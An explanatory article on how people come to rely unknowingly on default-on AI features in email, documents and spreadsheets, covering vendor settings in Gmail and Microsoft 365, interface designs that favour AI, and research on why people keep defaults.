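# Relying without knowing it on AI built into default software

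## What does it mean to rely on AI without knowing it?

Built-in AI features come with software that people use for other purposes, such as writing email, editing documents or working in spreadsheets. They summarise message threads, draft replies, finish sentences and fill in cells. Many are default-on, meaning they are active unless the user or an administrator switches them off. A person can therefore use AI for months without having decided to, and sometimes without knowing it.

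On an ordinary morning, an office worker returns from a day off to a thread of thirty messages about a supplier contract. She reads only the summary at the top. When she types "Look f" in her reply, the grey letters "orward to seeing you" appear, and she presses a key to accept them. She runs "proofread" on a report, and the tool fixes two typos but also changes "sales may have dipped in March" to "sales dipped in March". Then she types categories beside the first few customer comments in a spreadsheet, and the software fills in categories for the other four hundred.

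On 10 November 2026, Google began extending thread summaries and a drafting tool called "Help me write" to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite, who have Gmail's "smart features" setting enabled (Google, 2026). Both features are on by default, and either the user or an administrator can turn them off.

### Presence, contribution and influence

The worker may lack any of three kinds of awareness. Awareness of presence is knowing that an AI feature exists and is on. Awareness of contribution is knowing which parts of a piece of work the AI supplied. Awareness of influence is knowing how the AI changed what one wrote, decided or believes. The morning's examples suggest that a worker can lack any one of these while having the other two, so someone who knows a feature is on may still not know what it contributed or how it influenced them.

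Suppose the ninth message in the contract thread was an objection from the finance department, and the summary left it out. The worker knows that AI wrote the summary and could point to every word of it. She lacks only awareness of influence, because she believes that everyone agreed and doesn't realize she believes it because of the summary.

With the report, she doesn't know what the AI contributed. She chose to run the proofreader, and she knows from experience that it makes her sound surer than she is, so she trusts her own conclusions a little less when she rereads them. But the tool merged its edits into the text without marking them, so she cannot say which sentences it changed.

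In the spreadsheet case, she is unaware only of the AI's presence. She can point to the four hundred cells she did not type, and she knows they convinced her that most complaints concern delivery, but she thinks an ordinary formula filled them. The case is a little strained, since she knows what the software supplied but not that it used AI. Her mistake matters in practice because someone who thinks a fixed rule filled the column will check a few rows and trust the rest, whereas a language model can get row 212 wrong and its neighbours right. Kraishan (2026) proposed the term "unconscious adoption" in *The AI Invisibility Effect* for benefiting from or being affected by AI without awareness or intent. The evidence was app reviews that seldom mention AI, and Kraishan grants that the reviewers may have noticed it and not cared.

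Influence is the hardest of the three to know about, because it involves comparing what one wrote or thought with what one would have otherwise. Welzel and Vincent (2026) made such a comparison in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They then scored how similar every response was to the AI's suggestion for that task. The responses from people who had not seen the suggestion gave a baseline for how similar two texts about the same story would be anyway.

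Seeing the suggestion raised word overlap from 0.093 to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match in positive or negative tone from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity of meaning also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Of the 37 responses that reported using the suggestion, 22 said it gave direction and only 10 mentioned wording. The shifts and the sample are small, and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. Even so, they could see a drift in tone that a lone writer would struggle to detect, because she has no baseline to compare her own report with.

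### What counts as AI

Office software has no clear line between AI and other features. The simplest spell-checkers compare each word with a dictionary. N-gram models predict words by counting how often words follow one another. Neural networks learn subtler patterns from very large collections of text, and the large language models built from them can write a whole email from a one-line instruction.

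The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, distinguish AI from other software largely by whether a system infers how to generate its outputs or only executes rules that people wrote. Spam filters and next-word predictors count as AI, but a spreadsheet without AI functions and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's do not. Less intuitively, linear regression can fall outside the definition even though it fits itself to data, while language software built on hand-encoded grammar can fall inside it. The Commission concluded that no exhaustive list is possible.

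Even a single grey phrase can straddle the range. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, described the system that Google built to finish Gmail users' sentences. It blended a neural network trained on billions of emails with a small n-gram model trained on each user's own sent mail:

P(next word) = α × P(personal model) + (1 − α) × P(general model)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and in Google's tests suggestions most often matched what people wrote when α was 0.4. Each prediction therefore came partly from plain counting and partly from a neural network, and the user would learn very little by asking which part made the phrase "AI".

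A feature's effect on the user's work is a better guide to whether it matters for unnoticed reliance than the technique behind it. The relevant features generate, rewrite, summarise, rank or fill in content. Ranking is included because sorting an inbox by importance affects which messages a person reads at all. Correcting the spelling of "recieve" is a borderline case that mostly falls outside this group. A proofreader that deletes "may have" clearly belongs in it, because the deletion can make a claim sound more certain than the writer intended.

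### How an inline suggestion is made

An inline suggestion is text, code or a cell value that appears where the user is working, and that the user can accept, ignore or edit. Chen and colleagues describe step by step how this works in Gmail.

1. The writer types. Some tools wait for a pause, but Smart Compose sent a new request to Google's server with each keystroke.
2. The server adds context: the subject line, the message the writer is answering, the date and time, and the writer's locale. This is how "Happy Thanksgiving" can appear in the right month, and "behaviour" with a "u" for a British user.
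3. The model processes the text so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A procedure called beam search extends several candidate phrases by their likeliest next words, keeps the best few, and repeats until each phrase reaches a full stop or a length limit.
4. The system scores the finished phrases. It displays only the top one, and only if the score clears a threshold.
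5. Grey text appears after the cursor. One key turns it into ordinary text, and typing something else makes it vanish.

The score in step 4 is the average log probability per word:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(word *i*, given everything before it)

where *n* is the number of words in the phrase. Averaging stops short phrases from winning merely by being short. Take a two-word phrase whose words have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and a four-word phrase whose words all have probability 0.9. The raw sums of natural logs are −0.33 and −0.42, which favours the short phrase. The averages are −0.16 and −0.11, which favours the long one.

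Several of Google's engineering choices affect what a user can notice. The company required nine in ten responses to arrive within 60 milliseconds, less than the tenth of a second that people experience as instantaneous, so users don't notice a delay that would reveal that a request has left the computer. Google also set the threshold for showing grey text to hit a target frequency, so how much of it appears is partly a product decision.

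Filtering is even harder to see. In testing, Gmail offered a suggestion containing "him" for a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" for the same sentence about a nurse, so Google removed every suggestion with a gendered pronoun. Gmail users could not tell from the grey text that anyone had made that choice. Far larger models have appeared since 2019, but grey text still works in roughly the same sequence of request, prediction and display. Once the writer presses the key to accept a suggestion, its words usually look like all the others, with no visible trace of the AI's contribution.

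### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

In everyday speech, people conflate four things that differ in practice. *Use* means only that a feature runs and its output reaches the person. *Reliance* means that the output shapes the person's work or judgement, whether or not they chose to let it. *Overreliance* means following the output when it is wrong. *Dependence* is how much worse a person performs when the AI is taken away, which researchers can measure in several ways.

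The worker uses grey suggested text whenever it appears, but she doesn't rely on a phrase that doesn't affect what she writes. If she relies on a summary that happens to be accurate, she isn't overrelying on it. She can overrely on one wrong category in the spreadsheet without being dependent on the AI, since she could have sorted that comment herself in seconds. Someone who accepts only correct formulas never overrelies on them, but may still be dependent because they can't write one unaided.

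Research on AI advice usually sorts outcomes into a two-by-two table.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, defines it as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is only complying. In practice, people sometimes reject correct advice and sometimes accept incorrect advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The second figure passed 10% when two AIs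 agreed on the same wrong answer.

As the words "started out correct" imply, the table covers only cases where the person had an answer before seeing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines each outcome by an initial decision, the AI's advice and a final decision. The common measures surveyed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also can't be calculated without a first answer. "Switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far they move from their first answer towards the AI's. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

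The worker had no first answer about the contract, because she learned what there was to decide from the summary itself. Every sentence in the summary was true, so she had no false statement to reject, but it left out an objection. She could have caught the omission only by reading the thread, which is the work the summary replaced. She never decided to accept the summary, so she does not fit naturally into the table. But the summary misrepresented the thread and she acted on it, and any useful notion of overreliance has to include that.

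The table fits the other features only loosely. One keypress can accept four hundred spreadsheet values, some right and some wrong. A grey phrase that a writer ignores counts as rejected, but Welzel and Vincent point out that seeing a suggestion might still change what a person writes next. Every suggestion in their experiment had passed an accuracy check, so the table's bottom row was empty by design, yet participants' writing still shifted. They call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases of demonstrated harm.

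A grid in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) comes closer to what is needed. It classifies the AI's advice as better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. That covers the omitted message, because a worker who read the whole thread would probably have found it. But nobody observes the answer she would have reached, so finding out requires a comparison group or a period without the AI.

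### When unnoticed help does no harm

Not all unnoticed help is a problem. When software corrects a misspelled "receive", the writer gets the intended word, and a notice about the correction would take more attention than the error did. Refusing good help can also do harm, as in the grid's example of under-reliance, a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that text that becomes more like a good suggestion may be better for it.

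Kraishan goes further and suggests that people may be happier with AI they do not notice. Apps with AI features averaged 0.59 stars less than apps without them, but in a fuller statistical model they rated 0.41 stars higher. Kraishan takes this to mean that the dissatisfaction comes from users who notice the AI. The numbers support this only weakly. Accounting for whether a review mentioned AI reduced the gap from 0.59 to 0.48 stars. Apps with AI features rated higher only after the model also included other factors, such as review length.

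European law already makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (2026) explain rules that have applied since 2 August 2026, including a duty on providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The guidelines exempt spelling and grammar correction, along with light polishing that leaves meaning and style unchanged. Summaries need the mark, as do rewrites that change meaning, but the mark need not be visible to the user. Single words and data labels fall outside the duty, so the worker's spreadsheet categories probably do too. Text auto-completion falls outside a separate duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

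Change of meaning is a sensible place to draw the line, and it is compatible with Welzel and Vincent's concerns. They worry about adoption when the writer does not know how far the AI shaped the text, when it defeats the purpose of the task, as in an exam, or when the result misrepresents the writer's views. But the line is hard for a user to apply, as the proofreader example shows. Under the guidelines, the two typo corrections are exempt, while the deletion of "may have", which turned a guess about March into a statement of fact, arguably is not. The same click made all three edits, and the worker cannot tell which kind she is getting unless the software shows them to her.

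## How do AI features come to be switched on in email, documents and spreadsheets?

The vendor decides whether a built-in AI feature is on by default. An administrator can change that default for a whole organisation, and users can usually change the setting for themselves. If neither does, the vendor's default applies.

On 10 November 2026, Google began adding thread summaries and "Help me write" to Gmail for ordinary work and school accounts. Personal accounts and some Workspace editions already had both features, as Sood (2026) pointed out in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*. Google allowed up to 15 days for the features to appear, so until about 25 November one colleague could have had them while another did not.

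### Three levels of control

Whether someone gets the new tools depends on Gmail's smart features setting. Google turns this setting on by default everywhere except the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the UK. A firm in Chicago could therefore get the newly announced tools without anyone there doing anything, but a firm in Lyon would not get them unless someone had turned smart features on.

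Google tells administrators that the default depends on where the organisation's domain is based, but tells users that it depends on where they live. Someone who lives in Lyon and works remotely for the Chicago firm could reasonably expect either default.

The law probably explains most of the difference. In the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, Google's legal basis for processing users' email to provide smart features is their consent, and it treats turning on the setting as giving that consent. It could hardly treat the setting as consent if it were already on. Google's legal explanation doesn't cover Japan. Google has also asked some users to choose instead of silently applying a default. According to its *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, users got a pop-up in Gmail asking them to choose if an administrator in Europe or Japan set nothing.

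Administrators have two tools. Every organisation gets the weaker one, which sets smart features on or off by default for all users, but any user can override it. The stronger tool can disable Gemini, Google's AI model, in Gmail or other individual programs, and for some departments and not others. Gemini, too, is on by default. Google offers the stronger tool only with Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and a few education plans, so a small business on a cheaper plan can't use it. 9to5Google reported that administrators were frustrated when they looked for an off switch and found none. Even with the stronger tool, a Gmail user can still ask Gemini about a file in Drive, Google's file storage, after the administrator has turned Gemini off for Drive.

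Users themselves control these features with two checkboxes, one for smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet and one for smart features across Workspace. Thread summaries work only if both are checked.

A summary is available only if the vendor has released the feature, the administrator hasn't disabled it, and both of the user's boxes are ticked. The vendor, the administrator or the user can therefore each prevent it. But outside the four regions, Google has all these settings on by default, so the feature can run for years without anyone at the customer's organisation having made a decision about it.

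Some features that are switched on produce output automatically, while others wait for a request. Grey suggested text appears as soon as a person starts typing. "Help me write" produces nothing until the user gives it an instruction, so turning it on by default only makes the option visible. Thread summaries fall somewhere in between. Google's announcement describes an overview at the top of long threads, but its instructions for computers tell the user to click "Summarize this email". People are more likely to rely on AI without noticing when its output appears automatically.

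### From Clippy to generated drafts

Microsoft tried default assistance long before language models. Office 97 came with an animated paperclip already switched on, officially named Clippit but better known as Clippy. When a user typed "Dear" at the top of a Word document and pressed Enter, it appeared and offered help writing a letter. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) traces part of the technology to a Microsoft research project that used probability to guess what a user was trying to do. The finished assistant nevertheless gave experienced Word users the same tips as beginners. Users could turn it off, but the setting was buried in the options and many never found it. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007.

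Gmail's later suggestions were much easier to miss than Clippy. Smart Reply offered a few short ready-made answers to a message, and Smart Compose showed its suggestions in grey text. Both now belong to the smart features setting, so they are on by default in most of the world and off by default in four regions.

Generative features then replaced earlier ones in some of the same places on the screen. In early 2026 Google introduced Suggested Replies, which ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features* describes as an update to Smart Reply. It drafts a response in the user's own tone and style, rather than offering a stock phrase as Smart Reply did. In the same launch, Google made "Help me write" free for all Gmail users. The launch began in English in the United States, according to CBS News' *Gmail now uses AI to help you write messages*.

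Google released Gmail's thread summaries first to people who paid for its AI plans, then to free users in the US, and in June 2026 to users worldwide (Android Authority, *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone*, 2026). In November it added the remaining work and school accounts. By then, people who did not want the summaries had to turn them off.

### What is on in late 2026

Google hasn't made all its new email tools available on the same terms. AI Inbox and Gmail Live, a voice assistant that searches a person's messages, reached Workspace users in October 2026, but only English speakers in the US (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*).

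In September and October 2025, Microsoft added Copilot Chat, its main built-in AI feature, to Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. It is a chat panel that sits beside the open file or message. Employees without a paid Copilot licence got the panel if their administrator's settings "pinned" Copilot Chat, according to a Microsoft notice that PUPUWEB (2025) reposted. Administrators had to act only to change that setting, so an organisation that had already pinned the chat would have gained it in five more programs by doing nothing. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that Microsoft would also install its Copilot app automatically on Windows computers that autumn, except in the EEA. If so, Microsoft's exception was narrower than Google's, which also covered Japan, Switzerland and the UK.

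Word processors also have AI from outside suppliers. OpenAI told organisations in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) that access to ChatGPT for Word would be on by default from 1 October 2026. This default is weaker than Gmail's, because someone must still install an add-in, the organisation's Microsoft 365 administrator must allow it, and the user must open a sidebar and type a request (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Word*). Few people will do all that unknowingly. But the same add-in serves Excel and PowerPoint, so an employee who already had it for spreadsheets could presumably find ChatGPT in Word without having installed anything new.

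Google Docs and Google Sheets follow the same rules as Gmail. Gemini is on by default in the administrator's settings, but it also depends on the user's smart features setting. In Sheets, it includes "Help me organize", which builds tables, and Enhanced Smart Fill, which seems the closest match to the office worker's column of four hundred categories. A column filled this way looks like any other, so it is harder to recognise as AI output than an answer from Copilot Chat in Excel, which the user has to ask for.

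Code editors are a less clear case, because programmers often install an AI coding assistant on purpose. But Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) describe in *Imposing AI* how AI features they hadn't chosen appeared in Overleaf, the online editor they used to write the paper, in which scientists write documents as marked-up code. A few months before they finished, AI language suggestions began popping up. They dismissed the suggestions and wondered how long Overleaf would keep letting them do so.

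### Designs that make a feature hard to refuse

Over four months from September 2024, Beignon and colleagues collected 90 examples of new AI features from 53 programs. Their main concern is sustainability. Generative AI consumes electricity, water and minerals, and they argue that interfaces that push people towards it create demand that would not otherwise exist.

Beignon and colleagues describe two broad strategies. One is to surround AI with flattering imagery, such as sparkle icons and tireless assistants, which makes it seem effortless and hides its weaknesses. The other is to favour AI features at the expense of older ones, which companies do in four ways. The researchers compare each of these ways with patterns in an existing catalogue of deceptive designs.

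| What the design does | Example | Deceptive pattern it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Gives AI the most visible space | AI buttons take up nearly a third of a toolbar in Notion, a note-taking program | Visual prominence, nagging |
| Exempts AI from the rules for similar items | Snapchat keeps its AI assistant above all other chats, and users can't remove it | False hierarchy |
| Gets in the way of other functions | Qwant, a search engine, puts a large AI answer above its ordinary results | Adding steps |
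| Turns AI on by default | Strava, an exercise app, added AI comments to workouts with no way to turn them off | Bad defaults |

The three researchers drew the collection largely from software that they and their acquaintances used, and they give no counts, so it can't show how common each practice is. It also includes only features that companies labelled as AI. Beignon and colleagues concede that the designs aren't deceptive in the usual sense, since users know they are using AI. The last row of the table is therefore the most relevant to unnoticed reliance. Prominence arguably makes unnoticed reliance less likely, because an animated purple button at least shows people that the feature exists.

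Office software has further obstacles, the most awkward being a single switch that controls several features. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* describes no way to turn off summaries alone. Users can turn off smart features, but Google warns that this also disables AI-assisted writing and proofreading across Workspace. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complained that he couldn't have Gemini make tables in Sheets without also letting it read his email.

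By Google's description, a user who unticks only the Workspace smart features box should lose summaries but keep Smart Compose, Smart Reply and the tabs that separate promotions from personal mail. Summaries need both the Workspace and Gmail settings, while the other three tools need only the Gmail one. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) lists everything the two settings control together, so the user may expect to lose more than she would. She would have to compare several help pages to work out which tools she can keep.

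When Google introduced a single all-or-nothing setting for smart features, it said it wanted to make the data processing behind them easier to understand. It cited its own user research and regulators' emphasis on comprehensible choices, as BetaNews' *Google adds new privacy setting to Gmail* reported. One switch is easier to understand than ten, but it doesn't let users choose which features to keep, and this became more limiting as Google put more features behind it. Google has since split the control, and its handling of these settings in 2025 led to a lawsuit.

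Companies can also replace an older tool with an AI version. In July 2026, *Microsoft is moving another Outlook feature behind a Copilot paywall* (Endicott, 2026) reported that Microsoft was retiring Outlook's free Meeting Insights in favour of a paid Copilot equivalent. The price makes that change hard to overlook. The move from Smart Reply to Suggested Replies is easier to miss, because someone who chose stock phrases years ago may now be getting whole drafts under the same setting. Companies also move the buttons that open AI features. In *Copilot entry point changes in Word and handoff to Agent in chat* (2026), Microsoft told administrators that it was rearranging how people reach Copilot in Word, that no policies would change and that they had nothing to do.

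Turning an AI feature off can also take more steps than using one. According to Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, to turn that feature off on a computer, a user has to open Gmail, open the full settings, scroll down the General tab to the Workspace smart features, open another menu, turn off the setting and save. Accepting a grey suggestion takes one key. Some companies also make refusal temporary. Beignon and colleagues found buttons that offered "maybe later" where a user might have wanted "no".

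### Why vendors choose "on", and when they retreat

Google's stated reason for the November rollout is convenience. It says that teachers, students and professionals are burdened by crowded inboxes and careful replies, and that the features remove "the friction of manual sorting and drafting". Microsoft had a similar aim for Clippy, its paperclip assistant. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office 97 design team, later explained that every workplace relied on a guru who knew how Word really worked, and that Clippy was supposed to be that guru. People who don't know their way around the software would get little use from a helper they first had to find in the settings.

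Beignon and colleagues also see commercial motives. Companies have invested heavily, expecting people to use AI, and high usage helps to justify the investment and higher prices. They point to Microsoft's announcement in January 2025 that Microsoft 365 would cost 43% more for individuals and 30% more for families, an increase that later led to legal cases. They infer these motives from interfaces and public statements, so their reading is plausible but not demonstrated. The features could also be useful even if companies have these motives.

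Vendors sometimes back down, though perhaps less often than headlines suggest. In *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*, Moore (2026) reported on 6 July 2026 that people would be able to turn off the AI in Teams, Microsoft's video meeting program, including Copilot, a note-taker called Facilitator, and an automatic meeting recap. But Windows Central's *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* explained that ordinary participants would not get the switch. Microsoft reserved it for licensed organisers and presenters, and postponed its release in stages from June to mid-September (Microsoft, 2026).

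In January 2026 Microsoft was already describing a button for turning Copilot off during a meeting, in a notice reproduced in itelio's *Copilot in Teams meetings*. The July plan added an indicator to show everyone else in the meeting whether the AI was active. Turning the AI off also stops recording and transcription, so an organiser can't have a transcript without AI. Microsoft eventually changed the default for Clippy, but where an organisation's policy allows it, the AI in Teams still comes on automatically whenever someone starts a transcript.

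## Why do people leave a default switched on?

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default: changing it takes effort, people may treat it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and once they have it, they tend to judge any alternative by what they would lose. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these ease, endorsement and endowment.

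Suppose the office worker with the thirty-message thread opens Gmail's settings and finds that smart features are on. She may leave them on because she doesn't want to compare help pages to find out what else she would lose. She may assume that her employer's IT department had a good reason for allowing them. Or she may be used to the summaries and feel what psychologists call loss aversion, in that losing them would bother her more than getting them pleased her.

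Explanations based on effort, advice or loss assume that the user has looked at the setting. Someone who has never opened the menu hasn't considered turning the feature off. Inattention is therefore a separate reason, and for built-in AI it is probably the most important one, since vendors often add features to software that people already use. It also needs a different remedy, because a shorter menu only helps people who know the setting exists.

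Complexity and inattention are easy to mix up as reasons for keeping a default. Sitzia, Zheng and Zizzo (2012) ran an experimental market for services in which people often stuck with defaults that left them worse off. Complicated, bundled tariffs explained much of this, but Sitzia and colleagues found that researchers overstate the role of complexity if they ignore inattention.

### Pensions and organ donors

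Some of the clearest evidence comes from workplace pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company where employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan until 1 April 1998. From that day, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a conservative money market fund unless they opted out. After 3 to 15 months' service, 86% of employees hired under the new system were in the plan, compared with only 37% of the previous year's recruits at the same stage.

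The default also affected how much people saved. Of the new participants, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with only about a tenth of earlier participants. Madrian and Shea calculated that if automatic enrolment had merely drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the new employees would have contributed 3%. In fact 65% did, so roughly one new employee in eight would probably have joined anyway and picked a different rate. They attribute these employees' staying at 3% partly to inertia and partly to their taking the rate as investment advice from the company.

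Organ donation is the more famous example. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates across European countries. Consent ran from 86% to almost 100% in countries where people count as willing donors unless they object, and from 4% to 28% in countries where people have to sign up. Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and with no default, 79% did. Changing the answer took only one click, so effort can't explain much of the difference between the two defaults.

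Registered consent doesn't always lead to donation. In an opt-out country, "consent" may mean only that a person never objected. Families can still refuse, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and hospitals need the capacity to carry out transplants. After allowing for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. This is a useful increase of about 16%, but far smaller than the gap of nearly 60 percentage points in consent. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a policy review, concluded that presumed consent is only one of many factors and stressed investment in the health system.

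A count of people with an AI feature switched on has the same weakness, because it includes those who never read a summary or accept a suggestion.

### The dispute over nudges

Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average). For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

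Effects varied widely around the average. The default clearly raised the option's share in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered it in two. Effects tended to be larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger ease, endorsement and endowment. Studies rated higher on endorsement or endowment had larger effects, but ease made no detectable difference.

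That last result is weak evidence against ease as an explanation, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, once began requiring people who refused organ donation to provide a notarised statement instead of ticking a box. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites research on healthy eating in which making good food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels.

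Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from nudges of many kinds and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Critics replied that much of this figure came from publication bias, the tendency for studies to be published more often when they find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) puts the corrected average at 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applies three corrections and reports averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

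Neither critique shows that defaults don't work. Maier and colleagues' estimate for "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence mildly favoured a real effect. Szaszi and colleagues, who included Goldstein, exempted defaults from their doubts and cited Jachimowicz and colleagues in support.

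One of the corrections, "trim and fill", allows a rough comparison between defaults and nudges in general. It looks for a lopsided pattern in published results, estimates which studies are missing, and adds them back. It cut the average for nudges in general to 0.08. Jachimowicz and colleagues had already applied it to defaults alone, where it raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They urge caution about their bias tests because the results vary so much, so 0.80 isn't a reliable estimate. But the default studies at least don't show the lopsided pattern that led to the large cut in the general average.

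In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) suggest that researchers may not bother to run or publish studies of defaults because everyone already expects them to work. The bloggers also doubt that an average across all nudges means anything. The largest food effect in the pooled data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served them bigger portions.

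Researchers still disagree about the average effect of nudges. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the effect of nudges in general was again indistinguishable from zero after correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages of 2022 assume that true effects are spread symmetrically, which implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. Among nudges that worked in the intended direction, the same models imply an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

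The dispute doesn't overturn the strongest individual findings on defaults. The pension result came from one company's own records before and after a rule change, so correcting a pooled average doesn't affect it. The average of 27 percentage points is less useful, because the effects vary too much for it to predict how many people will keep a particular AI feature.

### Forgetting to switch back

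Software companies have long behaved as if defaults matter. Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* cites evidence from the US government's 1990s case against Microsoft. Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that agreed to distribute it as the default browser, and from 20% to 30% at other providers. However, the providers weren't a random sample, and the figures don't distinguish customers who liked Explorer from those who never thought about it.

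A field experiment on search engines does separate them. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users, nearly all of whom searched with Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. The final analysis covered 1,461 people. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. They offered a second group $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. They offered a third group money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again.

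When Google users simply had to choose, only 1.2% switched to Bing, which suggests that most used Google because they preferred it, or at least thought they did. In the second group, 46% of those who took the $10 were still using Bing two months later, although they had been free to go back after two days. In an exit survey, 38% of those who had stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

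The exit survey lumps forgetting together with effort, so Allcott and colleagues used a model to pull them apart. In simplified form:

share who leave the default = (1 − φ) × S

Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never paid attention to their search engine setting (plausible range 20% to 41%), and that switching cost users less than one cent per fortnight. If switching were costly, far more people should have changed when the researchers walked them through it, and hardly anyone did. But people who were not asked again stayed with Bing more often than people who had to make a fresh choice.

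The same data show roughly how many people had changed the setting on their own. By the paper's percentages, about 1% of Chrome users had moved from Google to Bing before the experiment, while about 27% of users of Microsoft's Edge browser had moved from Bing to Google. The second figure is shaky because only about 66 people in the sample used Edge. Still, people do leave defaults they dislike enough, which fits a conclusion in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, that a nudge works or fails depending on whether the person already wanted the option.

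Inattention could well be more common with office AI. The people who forgot about Bing had been paid to change the setting themselves, with instructions in front of them. A Gmail user who got thread summaries in a general rollout may never have changed a setting at all. Effort probably matters more too, because turning off Gmail's summaries can also remove proofreading, while changing a search engine doesn't disable anything else. Allcott and colleagues add that they may have underestimated the difficulty of changing a default at work, because their participants didn't sign up on computers managed by an employer.

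### What 90% and 15% reveal

In a hypothetical example, a company adds an AI drafting feature to its email program, switched on by default for a randomly chosen half of its customers and off for the rest. After six months, 90% of the first group still have it on, and 15% of the second group have turned it on. The default effect is the difference, 75 percentage points.

If nobody picks the opposite of the default out of sheer contrariness, the customers divide like this:

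| Type of customer | Share | If the default is on | If the default is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature either way | 15% | Keeps it | Turns it on |
| Goes without it either way | 10% | Turns it off | Leaves it off |
| Goes along with the default | 75% | Keeps it | Leaves it off |

If 90% of customers keep a feature that is on by default, but only 15% turn it on when it is off by default, the share who would want it if they thought about it could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. The 75% in between have the feature only if someone else switches it on for them. Some of them may like it, some may not care, and others may not know it is there. The company would be guessing about these people if it announced that 90% of customers choose to keep the feature, and so would a critic who answered that only 15% want it.

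The choices of the people who did act are weak grounds for narrowing the range, because there is little reason to think their tastes are typical. People who go into the settings probably have stronger opinions than people who don't, or know the menus better. They make up 25% of customers, and 60% of them, or 15% of all customers, chose the feature. We could infer that 60% of all customers want it only if everyone else had the same tastes.

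Making everyone choose is a better way to learn about the 75%, and the results can differ from case to case. In the online organ donation experiment, people who faced no default agreed to donate nearly as often as those who had to opt out, so the opt-in default had lowered agreement. Most Google users who had to choose stayed with Google, so their default was already close to what they would have picked.

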